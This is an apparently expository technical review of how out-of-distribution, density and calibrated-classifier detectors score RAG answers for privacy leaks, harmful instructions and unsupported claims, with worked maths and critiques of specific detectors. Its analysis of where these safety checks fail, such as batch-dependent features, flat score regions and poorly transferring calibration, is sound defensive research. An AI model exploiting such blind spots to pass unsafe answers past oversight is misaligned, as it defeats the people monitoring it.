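# Out-of-distribution scoring methods for detecting unsafe answers in retrieval-augmented generation

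## What these detectors score and how they are measured

In a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, a search step retrieves passages from a document collection, called the knowledge base, and a language model uses them to answer a question. Such a system can reveal private details from the records it searches, give harmful instructions, or make claims that are not in the documents. Developers therefore add detectors that score each question or answer, then pass it, flag it or send it to a person for review. One family of detectors scores how far a text is from a reference set of examples chosen by the developers. Text far from this set is called out-of-distribution (OOD). These detectors often do well on test data that resembles the data they were built on, but their usefulness in practice depends on how well they perform on other inputs.

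### From question to answer

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies RAG systems that answer questions about COVID-19 vaccines, such as "How many doses do I need?" Its system follows the usual steps. An encoder model turns the question into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have nearby vectors. The retriever compares this vector with the stored ones by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The stored items are earlier questions with their responses. The retriever takes the ten nearest, a second model re-ranks them, and the best three go into a prompt with the user's question. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then writes the answer.

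*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) gives the general form of retrieval-augmented generation as r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q). The language model G receives an instruction i, the retrieved documents D and the question q, joined into a single text, and returns the response r. The paper's retriever ranked some 20 million Wikipedia paragraphs by shared words instead of embeddings and kept the top five, but the formula is the same for embedding-based retrieval. The formula does not restrict r to the content of D, and the model may draw on what it learned in training even if the instruction tells it to use only the documents.

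A detector can run at either end of the pipeline. A query gate scores the question q before the model writes anything. It adds little computation, because a system that retrieves by embedding has to embed the question anyway, and the model generates no answer to a blocked question. An answer check scores the answer r before the user sees it. Zafar, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Policy Enforcement Guardrails for Data-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, place their detector between the model and the user, arguing that filters earlier in the pipeline cannot catch what the model produces by combining passages or inventing details.

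Some detectors score the answering model's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally while processing or generating text, rather than the text itself. This requires access to the model's internals, which a firm renting a model over the internet usually lacks. Zafar and colleagues assume no such access and use embeddings from separate encoders.

### Three faults

Suppose a user asks the vaccine chatbot "Are some religions false?", one of the off-topic questions that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had GPT-4o write as attacks. The question is outside this chatbot's knowledge base, though it might fit a theology library. The retriever doesn't signal the mismatch, because some stored item is always the nearest, and the model can write a fluent answer from passages that are barely relevant.

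An unsupported answer is a different failure. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates answers that depart from the supplied text from answers that are factually wrong. It gives the example of an article stating that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary stating that the agency rejected it. That summary makes both errors, but an answer can make just one. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that leading models of the time answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the passages did not hold enough information for a definite answer. Those answers were correct but unsupported. Conversely, an answer that repeats a mistake in a passage is supported but false.

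An answer's support score depends on how support is defined. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a measure that penalises only claims that contradict the retrieved passages. The systems scored between 0.893 and 0.902 out of 1 with passages. Without passages, the score rose to 0.978 because there was nothing to contradict. If support instead means that the passages back up a claim, an answer written without passages has no support.

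The third fault is the unsafe answer, which breaks a stated policy. Zafar and colleagues give the example of a client described as a "52-year-old female litigator from Omaha with two children and a recent custody ...". The description contains no name, account number or address, so a filter for direct identifiers removes nothing, but together the details may identify one person.

Every word of that description could come from the retrieved file. A model can copy identifying details from a single passage or combine them from several passages that are each harmless. In both cases the answer is fully supported but still leaks those details. The model can also invent identifying details, which makes the answer unsupported as well. A support check would pass the copied version and might even rate it highly for following its sources closely.

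The same holds for harmful instructions. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia articles. The models gave the expected answer to between 6% and 26% of the questions without documents, and to between 41% and 91% when the documents included the article containing the answer. Automated safety judges called a smaller share harmful, but for every model that share was also highest when the article was present.

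Cleaning the knowledge base would help with such cases, but only to a limited extent. In experiments by An and colleagues, about 82% of the unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, came from sets of documents that two other models had judged safe. One answer used a document about police using GPS trackers to give advice on evading pursuit.

A question can fall inside the knowledge base, and correctly pass a query gate, but still get an unsupported answer. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) describes models that retrieve highly relevant passages and then ignore them, use only part of them, or override them with what they learned in training.

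Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues split the decision of when not to answer into two questions: whether the knowledge base can support an answer, and whether policy allows one.

| | Policy allows an answer | Policy restricts an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the knowledge base | Answer from the documents | Refuse |
| Outside the knowledge base | Decline or redirect | Decline, and optionally flag |

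Their detectors deal only with the vertical axis, so a harmful question that the documents can answer passes the gate and needs a separate policy filter, as the authors point out. A query gate described as a safety measure may stop a hostile question only because it is off-topic.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser make a related distinction between refusing because a request is harmful and refusing because the model can't find the answer in the documents. When they supplied random harmless documents, the five models gave the expected harmful answer at most 3.2% of the time, less often than with no documents. A system that looks safe because it can't find the answer may give a harmful one once someone adds a document that contains it.

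The grid sorts questions, but two of the three faults occur in answers. A lawyer's question about custody procedure belongs in the top-left cell because the documents cover the topic and policy permits it. If the reply describes the litigator from Omaha, the answer is still unsafe, and only a check on the answer could catch the problem.

### Why score distance from safe text

Training a classifier to check answers requires examples of both safe and unsafe answers, and the unsafe ones are hard to collect. Real privacy breaches are rare, and those that occur are too sensitive to share as training data. For medicine, Zafar and colleagues gathered 46,412 safe question-and-answer records from public sources, but they had to use three language models to write 47,916 unsafe examples.

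Unsafe text is also varied. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical* that defenders who train a classifier on known harms will always be behind, because they must keep adding new forms of attack to the training data and an attacker needs only one that is missing. They propose modeling safe text instead and treating distance from it as a warning. Their detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 ordinary prompts and no harmful ones. It uses embeddings from three encoders to measure where a new text falls relative to the safe examples.

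Whether a prompt is out-of-distribution therefore depends on the reference set. A request for a soup recipe is ordinary among T3's general-purpose prompts but out-of-distribution for a vaccine chatbot, and it is harmless in both settings.

Out-of-distribution scoring rests on the assumption that unsafe text looks unusual. Ganguly and colleagues defend this assumption for hostile prompts, arguing that an attack has to depart from the regularities of natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This is plausible for a jailbreak, a prompt crafted to get round a model's safety training, but less obviously true of a harmful question in plain English. The argument is harder to apply to answers, because an answer that leaks a client's details is not an attack and can be written in the model's usual style. Zafar and colleagues reject the assumption outright for privacy leaks. They point out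 that a clinical answer that leaks private information can be typical in tone, subject and task, and is unsafe because of how it links ordinary attributes to one person.

Still, embeddings capture more than tone, and they might reflect a cluster of personal attributes even when a reader would see nothing unusual in the answer. The assumption may well hold for some kinds of unsafe answer and fail for others, and tests are needed to find out which.

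### Thresholds, error rates and rare events

A detector turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. If higher scores mean "more likely unsafe", the detector flags every answer that scores above the threshold and passes the rest. The true positive rate is the share of unsafe answers it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of safe answers it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so a single pair of rates describes the detector at only one setting.

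Researchers summarize a detector's performance with two figures. One is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a random unsafe answer scores higher than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three unsafe answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the unsafe answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The one misranked pair matters more than this AUROC suggests, because the threshold has to drop to 0.4 to catch all three unsafe answers, and the detector then flags one of the three safe answers.

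FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unsafe items, meaning the fraction of safe items that the detector flags by mistake (Ganguly et al.). FPR90 is the same at 90%. A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a poor FPR95. On legal answers similar to its training data, one of the detectors that Zafar and colleagues built had an AUROC of 0.97 but an FPR95 of 18.5%. Its FPR90 was 7.2%.

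Neither figure depends on how common unsafe answers are, since each rate is calculated from only one class. This is convenient for comparing detectors, but the figures don't show how many of a deployed system's flags are correct, which the people reading the flags will notice first.

A detector that catches 95% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones can still produce mostly false alarms when unsafe answers are rare. If 1% of 10,000 answers are unsafe, the detector flags 95 of the 100 unsafe answers and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 95 of those 590 flags, or about 16%, are correct.

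In general, if a share π of answers is unsafe, T is the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

A test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items has π = 0.5, and 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct on it. Balanced sets are common in research. For instance, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues evaluated full RAG answers to 150 questions inside the vaccine domain and 150 outside it. A balanced set is fine for measuring T and F, but its share of correct flags does not transfer to live traffic.

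It is hard to say how rare unsafe answers are in practice. An and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 9.2% of questions with retrieval and 0.3% without, but all 5,592 questions were harmful by design, and ordinary users mostly ask harmless things. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) gives a rough indication of how rare unsupported claims are. It reports mean support scores above 0.96 out of 1 for all six configurations of a system running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. However, each configuration was tested on 76 questions, and GPT-5.1 was also the judge, so the true rate of unsupported claims could be higher.

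If about 1% of answers are unsafe and the detector still catches 95% of them, its false positive rate must fall below roughly 1% for at least half of its flags to be correct. At the legal example's false positive rate of 18.5%, about one flag in twenty would be correct. If only one answer in a thousand is unsafe, a detector with the original 95% detection rate and 5% false positive rate is correct in fewer than 2% of its flags.

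## How one-class and density scores work, and what theory says of them

A detector built from safe text needs a rule for turning an embedding into a number. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, give the usual starting point. They treat normal data as draws from a probability distribution with density p⁺, and define anomalies as the points where that density is low:

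A = {x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ}.

The threshold τ is low enough that normal data rarely fall in A. The definition relies on the concentration assumption, which says that most normal data fit into a small part of the space. Anomalies can lie anywhere else. Nobody knows p⁺ for safe answers, so each method below estimates it, or a proxy for it, from examples.

### Mahalanobis distance and Gaussian mixtures

The simplest estimate is a single Gaussian. Fitting it means computing the mean μ of the safe embeddings and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new embedding x is

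d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

In one dimension, the Mahalanobis distance d is the number of standard deviations between x and the mean. In many dimensions, a difference from the mean counts more in directions where safe answers vary less. The Gaussian's log density equals −d²/2 plus a constant, so distance and density rank answers identically.

Developers choose the encoder, whether to reduce the number of dimensions first, and how to stabilise the covariance matrix Σ when they have too few examples to estimate it well. Accounting for covariance can make a large difference. In an illustration by Ganguly and colleagues with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, plain distance from the mean had an AUROC of 0.733 and Mahalanobis distance had 0.944. The Mahalanobis score did much worse on their full benchmarks.

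A single Gaussian fits badly when safe answers form several clusters, because its peak may fall in the empty space between them. A Gaussian mixture adds up several Gaussians:

p(x) = Σ_c π_c N(x; μ_c, Σ_c),

where component c has weight π_c, mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c. The standard fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, alternates between two steps. It computes the probability that each component produced each example, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate every component's weight, mean and covariance. The score of a new answer is log p(x). Far from all the components, this score falls roughly with the square of the distance, and it has no lower limit.

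The main choices in a mixture model are the number of components and the form of their covariances. Ganguly and colleagues try between 1 and 64 components and pick the number with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Zafar and colleagues use eight components with full covariances. They first reduce their embeddings from 3,072 dimensions to 512 with principal component analysis, which cuts the number of separate entries in each component's covariance matrix from about 4.7 million to about 131,000. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the data vary most, so an answer that is unusual only in a discarded direction will get an ordinary score.

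### The one-class SVM

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the training examples without estimating a density. Its score is a weighted sum minus an offset:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ κ(xᵢ, x) − ρ, with κ(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²).

κ is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel. It is 1 when x equals the training example xᵢ and shrinks towards 0 as x moves away. Each example therefore adds a bump of height αᵢ to the score. x counts as inside the boundary when the bumps sum to at least the offset ρ, so f is positive inside and negative outside.

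Fitting means choosing the weights αᵢ that minimise ½ Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼκ(xᵢ, xⱼ), where the weights must sum to 1 and each must lie between 0 and 1/(νn), with n the number of examples. When ν is small, most examples lie inside the boundary and get a weight of zero. The examples with non-zero weight, called support vectors, lie on or outside the boundary.

The setting ν, between 0 and 1, is an upper limit on the share of training examples that fall outside the boundary and a lower limit on the share that are support vectors. With ν = 0.01, the value Zafar and colleagues used for law, the fit may treat up to 1% of its training examples as outliers. At ν = 1 every example has the same weight, and the one-class SVM's sum becomes an ordinary kernel density estimate up to a constant factor.

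γ controls the width of the bumps. A large γ makes them narrow, so the boundary closely follows individual examples and excludes new safe answers that fall between them. A small γ gives one smooth region that may include unsafe answers. Zafar and colleagues use the median heuristic, which sets γ from the median distance between training points so that the kernel value for a typical pair is not close to 0 or 1. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't depend on where the unsafe answers lie.

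### T3's neighbour features

T3, the detector of Ganguly and colleagues, fits its mixture or SVM to a short description of each text's neighbourhood instead of to the embedding. It adapts *Forte* (2024), a method for images, to text. T3 compares a reference set of m safe texts with a batch of n new texts. It draws a ball around each text, with a radius equal to the distance to that text's k-th nearest neighbour in its own set. It then computes four features for each new text y.

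| Feature | Value for a new text y | Neighbours that set the ball's size |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if y lies in at least one reference text's ball, otherwise 0 | Reference set |
| Density | Number of reference balls containing y, divided by km | Reference set |
| Recall | Share of reference texts lying in y's ball | Test batch |
| Coverage | 1 if at least one reference text lies in y's ball, otherwise 0 | Test batch |

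Precision is 1 exactly when density is above zero, and coverage is 1 exactly when recall is above zero, so the four features are two counts and a yes-or-no version of each. T3 computes them for each of three encoders, which gives twelve numbers per text. It scales every embedding to length 1, so the distance between two texts depends only on their cosine similarity: ‖x − y‖² = 2(1 − cos(x, y)).

To fit the detector, T3 splits the safe texts into two halves and computes twelve features for each text in one half against the other half, so that no text is its own neighbour. It then fits a Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM to these features. A new text counts as suspicious if its twelve features are unusual for safe text.

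Simulations in *Forte* support using neighbour counts rather than raw similarity. As the number of dimensions grew, mean cosine similarity shrank towards zero for both inliers and outliers, because random directions in high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. Precision stayed high for inliers but dropped for outliers. Ganguly and colleagues also tried replacing the balls with ellipsoids shaped by the local covariance, but these became so elongated in high dimensions that detection fell close to guessing.

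T3's Theorem 3.1 gives the feature values to expect when the new texts come from the same distribution as the reference texts:

- E[recall] = k/n
- E[density] = 1/m
- E[coverage] ≤ 1 − (1 − k/n)^m
- E[precision] → 1 as m → ∞

The result for recall follows from symmetry. If a new text y, one reference text and the other n − 1 texts in the batch all come from the same distribution, the reference text is equally likely to have any rank in closeness to y, so the chance that it is among the k closest is k/n. The same argument with the sets swapped gives the result for density, which means that a safe text lies in k reference balls on average. Precision tends to 1 because the balls fill the region of safe text as the reference set grows, provided the region is bounded and the probability density does not drop to zero within it.

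Ganguly and colleagues then consider new texts from a different distribution. If a share α of harmful texts falls where safe text never occurs, expected precision tends to 1 − α. If harmful and safe texts occupy the same region in different proportions, expected coverage falls below its value for safe text.

Their formula for that second case, which gives the limiting coverage of safe text as 1 − e^(−λk) with λ = m/n, needs a correction. With k = 1 and two large sets of equal size, the nearest text to y is equally likely to come from either set, so coverage should be 0.5, but the formula gives 0.63. That expression is an upper bound, and the actual limit is 1 − (1 + λ)^(−k). The argument that coverage falls when the distributions differ still works with the corrected formula.

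### When answers arrive one at a time

Recall and coverage use a ball around each test text, with a radius set by that text's neighbours in the test batch. T3 cannot compute either feature for a single answer on its own, because the batch must contain at least k other texts.

Batch size also matters, because the expected recall of safe text is k/n. Suppose a developer fits the detector by comparing one half of 40,000 prompts with the other half, then runs it on batches of 32. The expected recall of safe text rises 625-fold, from k/20,000 to k/32, and the fitted model may score that text as anomalous. In the version of T3 that Ganguly and colleagues built into vLLM, a program for serving language models, the code waits for a minimum number of texts before scoring them. They present this as a way to use the processor efficiently, but it also affects the scores.

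More seriously, the theorem's symmetry argument implies that neither recall nor coverage can distinguish a lone unsafe answer from a safe one. Suppose every other answer in the batch is safe. Those answers and the reference texts come from the same distribution, so when they are ranked by closeness to the unsafe answer, a given reference text is still equally likely to hold any place. Expected recall is again k/n wherever the unsafe answer lies, because a remote answer has remote neighbours and its ball grows until it reaches the safe texts. The same reasoning applies to coverage.

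Padding a single answer with stored safe answers to form a batch would make recall and coverage computable but uninformative. These metrics start to help when the batch contains more than k unsafe answers that lie close together. If 1% of answers are unsafe, three batches of 32 contain about one unsafe answer on average.

This leaves precision and density for answers that arrive one at a time. In a test of T3's components, those two alone had an FPR95 of 21–35%, compared with under 2% for all four. The test sets held many harmful prompts of the same kind, so if T3 processed them together, each harmful prompt had harmful neighbours. Recall and coverage would then have measured a clustering that is rare in live traffic. In their conference poster, Ganguly and colleagues describe the final step as testing on a mixture of safe and harmful texts, and the composition of that mixture affects the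 result.

### Two densities and a rule for abstaining

All the scores so far compare an answer with safe text only. Zafar and colleagues add a second model fitted to unsafe text. If σ_s(x) is the score of an answer under the safe model and σ_u(x) its score under the unsafe model, with higher scores meaning a better fit, the detector computes

δ(x) = σ_u(x) − σ_s(x)

and flags the answer when δ(x) exceeds a threshold τ. At τ = 0 it flags every answer that scores higher under the unsafe model.

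If both scores are exact log densities, δ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule then catches more unsafe answers at the same false positive rate. This assumes that every answer comes from one of the two distributions. For answers that fit neither, Zafar and colleagues add an abstention rule that sends an answer to human review if σ_s(x) < θ_s and σ_u(x) < θ_u. They set both thresholds once per detector, using a fifth-percentile rule on held-out data that resembles the training data.

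A one-dimensional example shows why the difference needs this rule. In it, safe answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), unsafe answers follow N(4,1), and a new answer lies at 12. Leaving out a constant that both log densities share, the safe one is −12²/2 = −72 and the unsafe one is −8²/2 = −32. The difference is 40, so the answer's density is e⁴⁰ (about 2 × 10¹⁷) times as high under the unsafe model as under the safe one. But the answer is twelve standard deviations from the safe mean and eight from the unsafe mean, so it resembles neither class.

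In this example δ(x) = 4x − 8. An answer at 4, the most typical unsafe answer, has a difference of only 8. An answer at −8 has a difference of −40, so it is classified as confidently safe even though it is eight standard deviations from the centre of safe text. The difference is linear in x because the two variances are equal. When they differ, the class with the larger variance has the higher density far enough out in both directions. The abstention rule abstains on the answers at 12 and −8 because both log densities are far below any threshold based on the fifth percentile.

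A pair of one-class SVMs behaves differently. Setting γ = ½ and ν = 1 simplifies the arithmetic and gives all examples equal weight. The two classes have the same shape, so their offsets are equal and cancel.

| New answer at | Difference of log densities | Difference of SVM scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 16 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 24 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 40 | 0.00000008 |

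At 12 both kernel sums are almost zero, so each SVM score is close to minus its own offset, and the difference between them is close to the constant ρ_s − ρ_u. With real samples the offsets would differ slightly, and at τ = 0 that chance difference would decide the verdict for every remote answer. The detector would flag them all if ρ_s were larger and pass them all if ρ_u were larger. The abstention rule again prevents this, since minus the offset is the lowest score an RBF one-class SVM can give.

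### Do SVM scores fall linearly?

Zafar and colleagues found that their SVM detector handled safe answers written in the style of leaky ones better than their mixture detector did. They attribute this to the shape of the scores, arguing that points outside the SVM's boundary "receive linear distance scores rather than exponential tail values". They also say that the mixture's log-likelihoods reach their lowest values on unfamiliar text.

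This is backwards for the RBF kernel they use. As x moves away from the training data, every term in the SVM's sum goes to zero, so its score levels off at −ρ, while the mixture's log-likelihood keeps falling.

An SVM's score is proportional to the signed distance from a flat boundary, which is probably where the idea of a linear score comes from. But that boundary lies in a space defined by the kernel. The RBF kernel gives every text a length of 1 in that space, so the distance stays bounded however far apart two embeddings are. A linear kernel would make the score linear in the embedding, but the score would then rise without limit on one side of the boundary, and some remote answers would count as extremely typical.

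The measured improvement holds whether or not this explanation is right, and the SVM score's lower bound could explain it equally well. When a safe answer falls between the clusters of the safe mixture, its safe log-likelihood can be so low that it dominates δ, and the detector flags the answer. Zafar and colleagues describe this problem themselves. An SVM score cannot fall below −ρ, so a poor fit to the safe model has a limited effect. The score also changes gradually just outside the boundary, where borderline-safe answers may lie.

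However, a bounded score does not support their further claim that SVM scores stay meaningful on inputs unlike the training data. Far enough from the training data, the scores carry no information about which class is closer. How often real answers get that far depends on γ. If each embedding joins the outputs of three encoders, each of length 1, two embeddings can be at most √12 (about 3.5) apart. With a small γ, the kernel may still be well above zero at that distance. Plotting the kernel sums of live answers would show whether any are close enough to zero for the score to be nearly flat.

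As Zafar and colleagues describe the system, T3+GMM and T3+OCSVM fit their density models directly to the joined embeddings. Despite their names, they do not use T3's neighbour features (precision, recall, density and coverage), so Theorem 3.1 does not apply to them. They can also score a single answer, which avoids T3's batch problem. The mixture uses embeddings reduced to 512 dimensions, while the SVM apparently uses all 3,072, so differences between their results may come from the missing dimensions as well as the shape of the scores.

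T3 also has a flat region, because precision and density are both zero for any text outside every reference ball, however far away it is.

### Objections of principle

Even an exact density would measure only how unusual an answer is, which is different from how unsafe it is. Ruff and colleagues point out that an image of a dog can be closer, pixel by pixel, to images of some cats than those images are to images of other cat breeds. They call the dog a semantic anomaly because it differs in meaning while its low-level features look normal. An answer that leaks a client's description could similarly resemble ordinary legal answers.

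Some anomalies are contextual. For example, a freezing day is anomalous in the Amazon rainforest but would be normal in Antarctica. The relevant density is then p(x | t), where t is the context. An unsupported answer fits the description of a contextual anomaly, because the same sentence can be right for one set of passages and baseless for another. A model fitted only to answer embeddings can't make that distinction, however well it estimates the density, because it has no access to the passages.

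Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a deeper objection. They argue that whether something is an anomaly should not depend on the coordinates used to describe it, at least with unlimited data. Density does depend on them. If an invertible function f converts x into new coordinates, the density becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. Its determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. Density falls where f stretches the space and rises where f compresses it.

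Suppose the logarithm of a positive quantity x follows N(0,1), and take two points, A at log x = −2 and B at log x = 1. B has about 4.5 times the density of A on the logarithmic scale, but A has about 4.5 times the density of B on the original scale. A density detector would therefore score A as more anomalous on the logarithmic scale and B as more anomalous on the original scale, even though the data are the same.

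Le Lan and Dinh show that, under mild conditions, an invertible change of coordinates can make any distribution uniform. All points then have the same density, so a density score cannot rank them. Other changes of coordinates can give the points almost any ranking. The argument assumes a perfect density model, so poor estimation is not the cause.

Mahalanobis distance doesn't change under any invertible linear change of coordinates, because the covariance matrix changes to match, but non-linear changes do alter it. RBF kernels and T3's balls depend on plain distances, so even stretching a single coordinate can change which texts count as neighbours.

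Another objection to density scores is that a point at the exact centre of the distribution would get the best possible score while resembling none of the data. In a 1,024-dimensional standard Gaussian, the density is highest at the centre, but almost all draws lie about √1024 = 32 units away from it. Ganguly and colleagues found that distances from the mean for 10,000 safe embeddings followed this pattern closely.

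The typicality test is a reply to this objection. It accepts a group of N points if

|H + (1/N) Σ log p(xₙ)| ≤ ε,

where H is the distribution's entropy, the average value of −log p(x), and ε is a tolerance. The test thus rejects points whose density is too high as well as points whose density is too low. In the Gaussian example it rejects the centre and accepts points about 32 units away.

In the same Gaussian, T3's reference points are about 45 units apart, so the centre lies inside nearly every reference ball. The density feature there is far above its usual value, and the model T3 fits on top can treat that as unusual too.

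The typicality test reduces each point to a single number, so it can accept points that are very unlikely. A vector with 32 in its first coordinate and zeros elsewhere passes because it is exactly 32 units from the centre, although a coordinate 32 standard deviations from its mean essentially never occurs. The theory behind the test also concerns large groups of points, whereas a detector that scores one answer at a time has N = 1. The test's results also depend on the choice of coordinates. In the uniform coordinates of Le Lan and Dinh, every point has the average log density, so the test accepts everything.

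Likelihood ratios handle the problem of coordinates better. They compare the density of safe text with a second density, such as that of general or unsafe text. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same determinant, which cancels in the ratio. So if the densities are exact, the difference δ of Zafar and colleagues does not depend on the coordinates.

The ratio's meaning depends on the choice of second density. Ganguly and colleagues object that methods comparing a fine-tuned language model with its base model assume that the base model covers every possible anomaly, and that running two models takes a lot of compute. The answer at 12 shows what happens when neither density covers a point. The abstention rule handles such points by comparing each density separately with a threshold, so the effect of the coordinates doesn't cancel as it does in the ratio. Whether the two-density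 detector recognises an answer as unfamiliar therefore still depends on the coordinates.

These results rule out a guarantee, but they don't imply that density scores fail in practice. Le Lan and Dinh choose their coordinates to defeat the detector, whereas developers use encoders trained to place similar texts close together. Relying on such an encoder assumes that it separates safe from unsafe answers, and Le Lan and Dinh ask for such assumptions to be explicit. An encoder trained mainly to match topics could place a custody answer that leaks information beside a harmless one, and no density model fitted afterwards could reliably tell them apart.

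## Calibrated probabilities, thresholds and abstention

A developer who has examples of both safe and unsafe answers can train a classifier to separate them instead of estimating a density. Depending on the data, a classifier output of 0.9 may mean that nine in ten such answers are unsafe, which would make it easier to use than a log density.

Papers on detectors use the word "calibrated" for at least three properties. A probability is calibrated if it matches observed frequency, so that about 80% of the answers given 0.8 are unsafe. A threshold is calibrated if a developer has tuned it on sample data to hit a target, such as a 5% false-flag rate. A method may also be called calibrated if it has a proof that, under stated assumptions, the false-flag rate on new answers will meet the target. A detector can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a Mahalanobis distance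 is not a probability, but a developer can still choose a threshold on it that flags 5% of safe answers.

### From score to probability

Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, z = w·x + b, and turns it into a probability with the logistic function:

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sum z equals the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). It is zero on the boundary between the classes, where p = 0.5.

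Guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe, produce a probability in a similar way. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) take the model's raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" as the next word, z_safe and z_unsafe, and apply a softmax to turn them into probabilities that sum to 1. The probability of "unsafe" is then σ(z_unsafe − z_safe), where σ is the logistic function.

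These raw probabilities are often too extreme. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that a network's probabilities can get worse even as its classification error falls. Developers can adjust the outputs afterwards, using labelled examples that the classifier was not trained on:

- Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and c, and replaces z with az + c.
- Temperature scaling fits one number, the temperature t, and replaces z with z/t. A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5. For example, t = 2 turns 0.98 into 0.875.
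- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down as the score rises. If five answers in order of score are safe, unsafe, safe, unsafe and unsafe, it assigns them 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but with few examples it gives unjustified probabilities of 0 and 1, as it does here. None of the three methods puts a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one (as long as a is positive), so they can't improve how a detector ranks answers.

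### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram groups predictions by confidence, the probability given to the predicted label. For each group it plots the share of correct predictions against the mean confidence, and perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|,

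where B_m is the m-th group and N the total number of predictions. Suppose a detector labels 800 answers with a mean confidence of 0.98 and gets 90% right, and labels another 200 with a mean confidence of 0.70 and gets 75% right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.074. The diagram would also reveal that the detector is overconfident in the larger group and underconfident in the smaller one.

A detector can have a low ECE even when many of its flags are wrong. Suppose it flags 100 answers and passes 900, all with a confidence of 0.9. If 60 of the flags and 840 of the passes are correct, overall accuracy is 90% and the ECE is zero, but only 60% of the flags are correct. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) distinguishes confidence calibration, which this ECE measures, from classwise calibration, which requires the probabilities for each class to be right. Even classwise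 calibration doesn't guarantee that a detector is useful. If 1% of answers are unsafe, a detector that gives every answer a 0.01 probability of being unsafe is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones.

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 public data sets. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on questions, at 14.4%, but its ECE ranged from 4.4% on one data set to 33.8% on another. Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the answers. On responses to jailbreak prompts, the classifier HarmBench-Mistral had an ECE of 3.0% when the answers came from Qwen and 30.1% when they came from Solar. Replacing the language model in a RAG system could therefore leave its answer check poorly calibrated, even if the questions and documents stay the same.

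The calibration of newer guard models also varies widely across data sets. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ECE of Qwen3Guard 8B ranged from 3.2% to 26.9% across seven data sets. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average ECE of the 13 models compared, at 8.75%, but it still ranged from 1.9% to 16.0%.

Recalibrating a classifier on one data set does little to improve its calibration on others. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature on XSTest, a small set of questions, and applied it to every data set. For Llama-Guard, ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, but the average over the other six question sets fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%. On answers, the method lowered average ECE for eight of the nine models, by at most 3.3 points, and raised it from 11.4% to 14.5% for the ninth, which had been the best calibrated. A single temperature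 either pulls all probabilities towards 0.5 or pushes them all away from it, so it can't correct a classifier that is overconfident on one kind of text and underconfident on another.

### When the share of unsafe answers changes

One cause of miscalibration has an exact remedy. Suppose the share of unsafe answers changes, but the safe answers as a group look the same as before, and so do the unsafe ones. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift. By Bayes' theorem, the odds then only need rescaling:

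new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)],

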